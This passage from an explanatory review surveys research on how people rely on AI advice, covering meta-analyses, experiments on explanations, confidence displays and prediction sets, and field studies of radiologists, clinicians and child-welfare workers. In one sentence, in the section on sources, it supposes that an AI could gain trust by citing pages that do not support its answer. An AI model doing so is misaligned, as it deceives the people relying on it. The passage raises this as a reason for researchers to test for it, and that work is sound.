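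The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and quality, so both analyses convert the results to a common unit called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average with AI − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much results vary between people. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small experiments' tendency to exaggerate effects. Suppose loan officers judge 70 of 100 loans correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If officers using a model average 75.3, g is about 0.53. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The baseline for augmentation is people alone, and the baseline for synergy is whichever does better alone, people or the AI.

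| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |
| Experiments where the AI explained itself | No significant difference | More augmentation (p = 0.002) |

In both analyses, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The newer estimate of this second difference, called synergy, comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies of generative AI didn't measure how the AI did by itself. The estimate shrinks to −0.20 without the eight experiments that fit the overall pattern worst.

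In a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI did better than people alone, by an average effect size of 0.62 where the AI gave explanations and 0.65 where it didn't. Synergy, which compares the combination with whichever of the two does better alone, averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to whether people or the AI are better at the task. Synergy averaged 0.46 where people alone beat the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better. They cite an experiment that used the same set-up for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. In classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the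 AI. People who know a subject may be better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

### Why the newer analysis favours explanations

The association between explanations and augmentation in 2026 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the experiments on many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, but a p-value of 0.002 would remain significant even after the usual correction for 20 comparisons.

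They call the finding exploratory mainly because nobody assigned explanations to the experiments at random, so the experiments with explanations may differ from those without in other ways. If researchers who included explanations also tended to use stronger models, for example, those models could account for the extra augmentation. The analysis can't rule this out because it examined each characteristic separately. The 2024 result has the same weakness, since some disadvantage of the experiments with explanations could have hidden a real benefit from the explanations.

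If the difference between the two analyses is real, it may be because the explanations changed. Most of the AI in the older experiments was not generative, and an explanation was often a set of highlighted words or feature weights. A language model can write an argument with facts and steps the reader hadn't thought of, as ChatGPT-5 may have done for the LSAT questions. The tasks also changed. Four of the twelve reviews that supplied the initial studies were about education, where explaining something may be the whole purpose of the help.

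Explanations may instead persuade people to agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right. In the newer analysis, augmentation was larger where the AI was better than people. In those experiments, more agreement would have improved people's results even if the explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The analysis found a link between explanations and augmentation but not between explanations and synergy, as we would expect from persuasion. But it had so few measurements of synergy that it could easily have missed a real effect.

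### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would keep the AI's answers fixed and randomly assign people to three groups. One would see only the answers, another would also see real explanations, and the third would see the answers with text that was as long and fluent as the explanations but only restated the answer. The third group is needed because an explanation can change people's answers without informing them, as the random highlights seem to have done in the earlier hotel review experiment.

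An experiment on whether explanations improve reliance should use an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that agreeing with it more often doesn't in itself raise their accuracy. Participants should answer each question before seeing the AI's answer, and the researchers should count separately how often people switch to the AI's right answers and how often they keep their own right answers when the AI is wrong. Half of the questions should be ones where an explanation lets people check the answer, such as LSAT questions, and half should be forecasts whose outcomes are already known, such as whether old loans were repaid. To detect a fall in overreliance from 35% to 25%, each group would need about 330 decisions on each kind of question in which only the person was right at first, and more if each person makes several.

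If real explanations beat the restated answers only on the checkable questions, Fok and Weld would be right about what makes explanations useful in practice. If real explanations also helped with the loans, that would mean people can use indirect clues, as decision theory allows. If the restated answers worked just as well, a lender could get the same effect by telling its officers to agree with the model more often.

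## Do confidence figures, sources and forced reflection work better?

A lender could show its officers a confidence figure, a list of possible answers or a link to a source instead of explaining a prediction. Or it could make them think before they see the prediction. Researchers have tested all these aids on volunteers. Several reduce overreliance, but often because people follow the AI less in general.

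### Confidence figures

In an early experiment, 72 people predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*). After making a prediction, they chose between their own and the AI's. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence, which was well calibrated.

People who saw the AI's confidence chose its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it chose the prediction about equally often at every confidence level. But seeing the confidence didn't make their final answers more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time and people alone 65%, and the AI did better at every level of confidence, so someone who rejected a doubtful prediction usually had no better answer. Nine more people saw SHAP values instead of confidence figures,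 and the values didn't help them tell doubtful predictions from safe ones. Each version of the experiment had only nine people, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

Chatbot users usually see no confidence figure and have to judge from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its own answer with how likely people thought the answer was to be right after reading the model's explanation. The table shows how well each measure ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

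| Model | Model's own confidence | People's confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Much of what the models' probabilities revealed about their mistakes was thus missing from the text, or people didn't notice it. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their actual confidence. When they analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers better, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When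 they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A loan officer who can phone an applicant's employer has a better alternative to relying on the model than these participants had.

### Learning to correct a distorted figure

People might learn from experience that an AI's confidence is too high. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgement. People judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time.

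| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | People's accuracy, last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence, but many never learned to read a reversed scale. Among those given the reversed scale, 44% were right in at most 60% of the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

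Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. The estimated starting values imply that people initially thought an AI that stated 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. They only had to lower b to correct for overconfidence, but they had to make w negative to read a reversed scale. Those who failed to do so ended with w close to 0, which means they ignored the AI's stated confidence.

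The task was easier than most real ones, where feedback can be slow. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. The confidence figures also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner could have been right 97% of the time.

### Prediction sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested conformal sets with 450 people. These sets are lists of possible answers that are longer when the model is less certain. The three tasks were naming objects in pictures shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. One group had no help, another always saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw conformal sets that contained the right answer about as often as the top three did.

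People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three answers on all three tasks. For emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. But the model's top answer alone was right 67.2% of the time on that task, and the model was also more accurate than people with sets at classifying names. The experiment had no group that saw only the top answer. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label, so some of their advantage may have come from giving a clear recommendation.

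*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) did include single answers. Its 600 participants labeled pictures, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. The researchers had blurred some of the pictures or covered them with artificial snow or frost. The table shows people's accuracy on these distorted pictures.

| Distorted pictures | With one answer | With ten answers | With a prediction set |
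|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, sets averaging 30 labels | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, sets averaging 91 labels | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Sets did worse than single answers when the model was reliable and better when it was unreliable. The model's top answer was right for one of the 20 hard distorted pictures, while the sets contained the right label for 18. People without AI got 24% right in the second row and 52% in the third, where the sets were no better than having no help. People also had to search through long lists. On hard pictures without distortion, they got 74% right with sets averaging eight labels and 53% with sets averaging about 51.

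The comparison isn't only about sets, because the single answers and lists of ten came with probabilities and the sets didn't.

### Phrases and highlighted words

People rely much more on answers that sound certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. They relied on answers that began "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, 68% of the time. The percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses.

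Microsoft suggests that designers use phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", citing an experiment on medical questions. Its 404 participants could also search the web. The AI was right on half of the questions. In two groups, half of its answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person or an impersonal form such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
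|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 81% | 64% |
| First-person doubt | 75% | 73% |
| Impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% (by coincidence) | 74% |

Only the first-person phrases made a significant difference. But the researchers had added them to right and wrong answers alike, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped because people did better with a web search than with this AI, so almost anything that made people rely on the AI less would have improved their answers. With a more accurate AI, the same phrases might have made people's answers worse.

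Software can also mark which parts of an answer are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions, four of which the AI answered correctly. One group saw a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer, another saw a figure for each reasoning step, a third saw doubtful words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

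The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with no sign that this increase was limited to right answers. Figures for each step made people check less often. They opened links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. People may take a detailed display of doubt as evidence that somebody has already checked the answer. However, the displays differed in more than their level of detail. For instance, the shading came from the model's word probabilities, while the other figures were the model's written estimates.

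### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, which few other aids have done. Noticeable contradictions in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, suggest that sources work because they make checking easier, whereas an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

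People often don't open the sources, though. In the medical experiment that Microsoft cites, people who saw the AI's answers clicked on a link for about a third of the questions, but reported using the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have counted reading the list of links as using the sources. If links alone reassure people, an AI could gain trust by citing pages that don't support its answer. Researchers testing the effect of sources therefore need to include some links to pages that contradict the answer, and record who opens them.

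### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by delaying the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such features reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. But people tended to perform better with designs they liked less, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy demanding thought.

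A stronger measure is to hide predictions that are likely to do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from wrong predictions but led to more missed diagnoses. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, and about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A hospital wouldn't know the true diagnoses in advance, so it would probably hide more correct predictions or show more wrong ones.

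### Three aids compared

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three aids in an experiment with 400 people. Everyone answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was wrong on the LSAT questions. One group saw ordinary advice. The others saw one of these:

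- a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information
- red highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an argument that implied the answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out.

The table covers LSAT questions on which the person and GPT-4o at first disagreed.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
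| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlights and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance, but neither significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed. The disclaimer did improve it (p = 0.04), but this wouldn't remain significant after the usual correction for comparing three aids, and the disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio for the jars. Blanchard and colleagues report that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids they reviewed, and that descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail look more promising.

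In the jar task, the implied advice left out the last step of the calculation. The share of people who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when it was helpful, and from 85% to 57% when it was unhelpful. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first estimate. Bo and colleagues note that answering alone first is already a kind of forced reflection, so the aids might have larger effects on people who go straight to the AI.

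### What a successful aid would have to show

People who follow an AI less often, whether or not it is right, benefit only if they are better judges than it is. In the earlier example of 100 loans, the officer followed the model in 20 of the 25 cases where only it was right and in 12 of the 15 where only she was right. If a warning reduced these figures to 15 and 9, her overreliance would fall by a quarter, but her score would drop from 78 to 76. If she were the better judge, with the 25 and the 15 swapped and the same rates of following the model, the warning would raise her score from 72 to 74.

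Suppose an aid lowers the share of right advice that people follow by x and the share of wrong advice by y. It improves their decisions only if

y × (cases where only the person is right) > x × (cases where only the AI is right)

For the officer, y must therefore be more than 25/15, or about 1.7, times x. If she responded to the aids as the LSAT participants did, she would get about three more loans right per 100 with the disclaimer, about one more with the implied answers, and about one fewer with the highlights. These figures are only illustrative, because the differences behind them are uncertain and people may treat loans differently from LSAT questions.

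The AI was wrong half the time in both experiments on medical questions and on the LSAT questions, which favours any aid that makes people more doubtful. Researchers should therefore test aids with an AI that is wrong about as often as the one people will use. When testing confidence figures or expressions of doubt, they should also show another group the same figures or phrases attached to answers at random. If that group does just as well, the benefit comes from general caution rather than from knowing which answers are doubtful.

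The benefit also has to last and be worth the time. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see on every answer. Their participants saw it only four times, while an officer handling forty files a day would see it forty times.

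## What happens with professionals and with systems in use?

Unlike a paid volunteer in an experiment, a loan officer knows the work, has information that the model lacks and answers for her mistakes. She also uses the same system every day, so she could learn when to doubt it or lose the habit of doubting it. Experiments with doctors test the effect of expertise, and records from hospitals and public agencies show what people do when the cases are real.

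### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Participants read descriptions of nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions. They came from 13 American states and included doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

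Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used a standard model with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they used a model the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations didn't prevent the drop. The explanations did make the problem visible, though. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes them highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

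The students in the husky experiment were much better than the clinicians at recognising a bad reason, but they were judging a whole classifier. The clinicians were diagnosing a patient, and the AI's reliance on bone density doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia.

No patient's treatment depended on these answers, and the 4.4 points combine the effect of the predictions with that of the explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment that separates the two. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. When they also saw a SmoothGrad map of the important pixels, they reached 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies as low risk for bias, and the most rigorous of those used non-expert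 participants.

Explanations may make professionals overconfident in a system's advice. In MIT CSAIL's *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi reports this effect in both experts and non-experts.

### Two readings of one X-ray

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists combined an AI's probabilities with their own readings of chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never received. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged judgement of five specialists.

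The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

The AI's average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Its predictions helped when they were close to zero, meaning that a condition was very probably absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when they were in the middle of the range, or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong. An ideal Bayesian agent can't lose by getting more information, so the radiologists must have been combining the two readings badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how with a formula:

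log-odds after seeing the AI = b × weight of the AI's evidence + d × log-odds before

For an ideal agent, b and d are both 1, and the weight covers only what the AI adds to the agent's own reading. The radiologists' b was smaller than their d, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. The paper calls this automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds the same in another experiment with AI recommendations. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

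Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Taken alone, the AI's output would multiply the odds by 4. But most of its evidence comes from a shadow she has already taken into account, and the new part should multiply the odds by only 1.5, which makes the correct probability 27%. Counting all of the AI's evidence would take her to 50%. Counting it with b at 0.5 would underweight the AI but still take her to 33%, which is too high.

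In Agarwal and colleagues' model, underweighting alone never makes an AI harmful, but double counting can. They conclude that a hospital should send most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's coauthors, and the physician Eric Topol have also called for a clear separation of roles. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's readings with their own correctly, this advice would no longer hold, because far more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist with AI.

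### Which radiologists benefit

Experience didn't protect the radiologists from bad predictions. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 participants from the same experiment. Years in the job, specialisation in chest images and previous use of AI tools all failed to predict who would benefit from AI assistance.

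The size of the AI's error mattered much more. When the AI's probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, was less than 20 points from the specialists', seeing it reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When it differed by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their average error by 16.8 points. Errors that large were rare, with 371 assessments in that group compared with 176,130 in the first.

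Yu and colleagues found no significant link between radiologists' skill and their improvement with AI once they measured the two on different cases. Measuring both on the same cases makes weaker radiologists appear to gain most, because a radiologist who reads a case unusually badly will probably do better on the next attempt, with or without AI.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the data on all 227 radiologists and measured their calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate than others with similar calibration, or better calibrated than others with similar accuracy. The benefit of calibration makes sense, since people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to take advice. But the average gain from AI was only half a percentage point, and the calibration result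 was no longer significant in several of Martin's checks, including one that used the ECE.

### Doctors with language models

The radiologists saw only probabilities, whereas a language model can also generate reasons for its diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that an AI improved diagnosis whether it served as a first or a second opinion. In both of the later trials, doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

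The meta-analyses found this pattern, augmentation without synergy, across many tasks. But an average over all cases can't show how often doctors accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) puts both effects in its title. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations themselves contained errors.

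### Five years of alerts about lung clots

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how years of use affect a doctor's judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied an AI that looks for blood clots in lung scans at an American health system. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, from before and after eight sites introduced the AI between 2019 and 2022.

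When the AI found a clot, the radiologist saw an orange alert and a preview of the image, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Radiologists rejected 30% of these findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed 2–3% of the time throughout. After five years, some radiologists were still rejecting about half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all.

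The drop from 30% to 12% may have happened because radiologists learned from later results that the AI was usually right, or because they stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they know how often the radiologists agreed with the AI but not which patients had clots. Pressure to avoid missing a clot, and liability for missing one, may also have contributed.

Follow-up scans don't establish whether the original diagnosis was correct. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI didn't find, both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the treatment may have worked.

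The typical radiologist moved the cursor over the preview for only about a third of alerts, so many may have paid little attention to the heat map. Radiologists who hovered over the preview for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of positive findings. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely hovered and among those who hovered most. Perhaps those who rarely hovered were ignoring the AI, while those who hovered most were checking it.

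Radiologists diagnosed a clot in about the same share of scans before and after the hospitals introduced the AI (10.11% and 10.25%). Patients' death rates also stayed roughly the same. The hospitals didn't assign the AI at random, so these comparisons can't show what would have happened without it.

### Call workers and the wrong risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers run a test that they couldn't ethically have set up. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong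 score.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they had the tool, but it influenced which ones they chose. Among cases whose correct score put them in the highest-risk group, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

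Nor did they follow it blindly:

| What the worker saw | Correct score | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Highest-risk label | Any | 66% |
| Highest-risk label | Below the highest-risk group | 57% |

In the first two rows, the workers saw similar scores but treated the cases very differently. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. The workers who saw the scores were not as good at noticing ones that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

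The workers had the caller's account and could look up the records themselves, including correct versions of facts that the tool had got wrong. They had also learned to do the job without a score. A worker who read the records and paid little attention to the score would have produced much the same result, so the data don't show that anyone noticed an error.

The screen showed no explanation either. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that listing the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records. Their benchmark, the recalculated score, is what the tool should have displayed, not the true risk to the child, and nobody visited the families whose cases the workers closed.

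### Judges and pretrial scores

Pretrial risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. Supporters expected the scores to sharply reduce the number of people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite one study that found no effect and another that found a much smaller reduction than expected. They attribute this largely to differences in how closely judges follow the scores.

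Those differences can also make decisions less fair. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap between Black and white defendants widened after scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the racial gap in investigations narrowed slightly.

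A change in the number of people in jail can't show whether judges followed the scores that were correct, because when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court.

### How a company decides to trust a model

Before any officer sees a prediction, somebody has decided that the model is good enough to use. For *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) observed such decisions at a large American internet company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months. They also conducted more than 50 interviews.

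One project tried to predict which customers would cancel a service. Of the customers that the better model flagged, about 30% canceled. A business analyst had hoped for 80% or 90%. The data scientists argued that 30% was valuable on such a hard problem. They also replaced their yes-or-no labels with a list of customers ranked by risk, which drew less attention to the mistakes.

Two business analysts who were shown the results called them useful within minutes, without checking a single customer's account. A list of the features that mattered most to the models impressed them because it matched what they already believed. One asked why a feature he considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager replied that the business might already be handling it well, in which case it would no longer predict cancellations. That could be true, but the list can't expose a bad model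 if a match counts in the model's favour and a mismatch doesn't count against it.

Another project concerned car loans for people with poor credit. Lenders usually approved applicants with a credit score above 500, so a data scientist trained a neural network to predict who was above that line. It was 76% accurate, but only after he deleted everyone with a recorded score range of 476–525, the applicants closest to the line and probably the hardest to classify. The business team disliked the accuracy figure and objected that nobody could explain how the network reached its results. They didn't trust it enough even to run a pilot test.

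Unlike in experiments, explanations here influenced whether a model got a trial, before anyone used them to judge a prediction. Passi and Jackson also saw people accept results because a senior colleague had produced them. These observations come from one company, so we can't tell how common they are, but a loan officer who hears that a model is 76% accurate has good reason to ask which applicants somebody removed from the data first.

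### Expertise, information and incentives

The medical experiments mostly agree with the laboratory ones. Professionals with AI often do better than professionals without it, but they seldom clearly beat the AI alone, and they gain little from pictures showing which parts of an image influenced its prediction. Bad predictions also mislead them. The radiologists showed both automation neglect and overreliance, since the same people gave the AI too little weight in general and still followed its worst errors.

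The call workers are the main exception, probably because they could see the correct facts behind a wrong score. Expertise alone can't be the reason, since the clinicians and radiologists were experts too. Outside information isn't always enough, because clinical history made radiologists more accurate but had no detectable effect on how much the AI helped them. The history added evidence about the patient but didn't show where the AI had misread the image, whereas the call workers' records directly contradicted the tool's inputs.

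The kind of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias, the habit of following a system despite signs that it is wrong, mostly in diagnosis and in cockpits, while they have found people rejecting good advice mostly when the task is to forecast what someone will do.

Money seems to matter less. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. The participants did about as well as the radiologists who originally diagnosed the patients, so they were probably taking the task seriously. But a bonus isn't the same as responsibility for a patient or a child. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that having to answer to others reduces automation bias and that time pressure can increase it.

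### What nobody has measured

None of these studies of systems in use recorded everything needed to measure appropriate reliance. The correct answer for each case is usually the hardest part to get. At the hospitals with the lung-clot AI, specialists could establish it by re-reading a random sample of the scans that the AI flagged in the first and third years, without knowing what the AI or the first radiologist had concluded. If radiologists had learned, they would accept more of the real clots in the third year and still reject the false alarms, but if they had stopped checking, they would accept more of both.

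The field studies also didn't vary the explanations. The lung-clot AI came with a heat map and the child-welfare tool came with no explanation, so we can't tell from them what difference an explanation makes. To test this, a hospital could turn off the heat map for randomly chosen scans while leaving the alert on. It would also have to follow patients long enough to see whether any difference affected their health, which the recent evaluations of the Epic sepsis model didn't do.

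The call workers had learned to read the records before they had the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards, who have never worked without a score, would correct as many errors.
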